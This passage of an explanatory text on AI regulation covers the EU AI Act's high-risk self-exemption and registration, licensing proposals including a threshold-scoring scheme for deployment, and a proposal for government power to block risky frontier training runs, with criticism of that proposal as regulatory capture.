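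The supermarket's hiring tool would not qualify for the EU exemption, which never covers profiling (using software to evaluate people from their personal data). An EU provider therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter check the tool's ranking, though an American agency using the same tool might be able to.

For systems that may be exempt from the high-risk requirements, the provider alone decides whether they are. It must document its reasons before sale and register the system in the EU database, and an authority can ask to see the documents. If the authority disagrees, it can require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them.

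In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration as part of its amendments to the Act, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in the version they agreed in 2026. This was important because an authority can use the list of self-exempted hiring products to pick out suspicious ones. Otherwise it would face the same difficulty as New York City, where nobody can tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

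### Licences and powers to block

Some people want AI systems to be illegal until an authority approves them. The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed this for high-risk AI, with developers having to justify their systems in advance. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced models in 2023. Their more modest 2025 bill would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme, but it would not require them to pass.

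*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a possible licensing scheme in which an assessor would score a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The authority would refuse permission if any score fell below a threshold for that use, and could revoke a licence after a serious incident. For example, if the threshold were 70, a hospital system that scored 90, 85, 88, 40 and 92 would be refused despite its average of 79, because its score of 40 for human control means that staff could not reliably override it.

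A separate minimum for each score is a good idea, since accuracy does not make up for a missing off switch. But Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so the formula as written would make more dangerous systems easier to approve. Presumably the scale should be reversed. The proposal also leaves each jurisdiction to choose the thresholds, which is the hardest part.

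Critics of licences usually object that they make officials too cautious. If officials approve a system that injures people, newspapers will report it, but few people will notice the patients whom a rejected system would have helped. Licences also favour large companies, which can afford to wait months for a decision. A legislator could limit both problems by requiring licences only for a few dangerous uses, setting a deadline for decisions and giving applicants a right of appeal.

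Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to intervene even earlier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation for the most advanced developers that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

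The waiting period would give evaluators time but would not make the outcome depend on what they find. The power to block training would let officials refuse, but only before the model exists. They would have to rely on a forecast, which they could base on the previous model's test results, the planned computing power and the company's security. However, blocking training could prevent the kind of harm that occurred during testing in 2026, which a deployment licence would come too late to stop.

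David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term usually describes a regulator that serves the companies it should control. Here the worry is that Anthropic would help write rules that it can afford to follow and new competitors cannot. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, but that alone does not make them bad, and the plan would also restrict Anthropic's own training and research. Whether the charge is fair depends largely on who would write the criteria for blocking a training run. If officials set and published them, and applied them to the established companies first, the charge would be hard to sustain. If the companies' own experts wrote them, a new competitor would have good reason to distrust a refusal.
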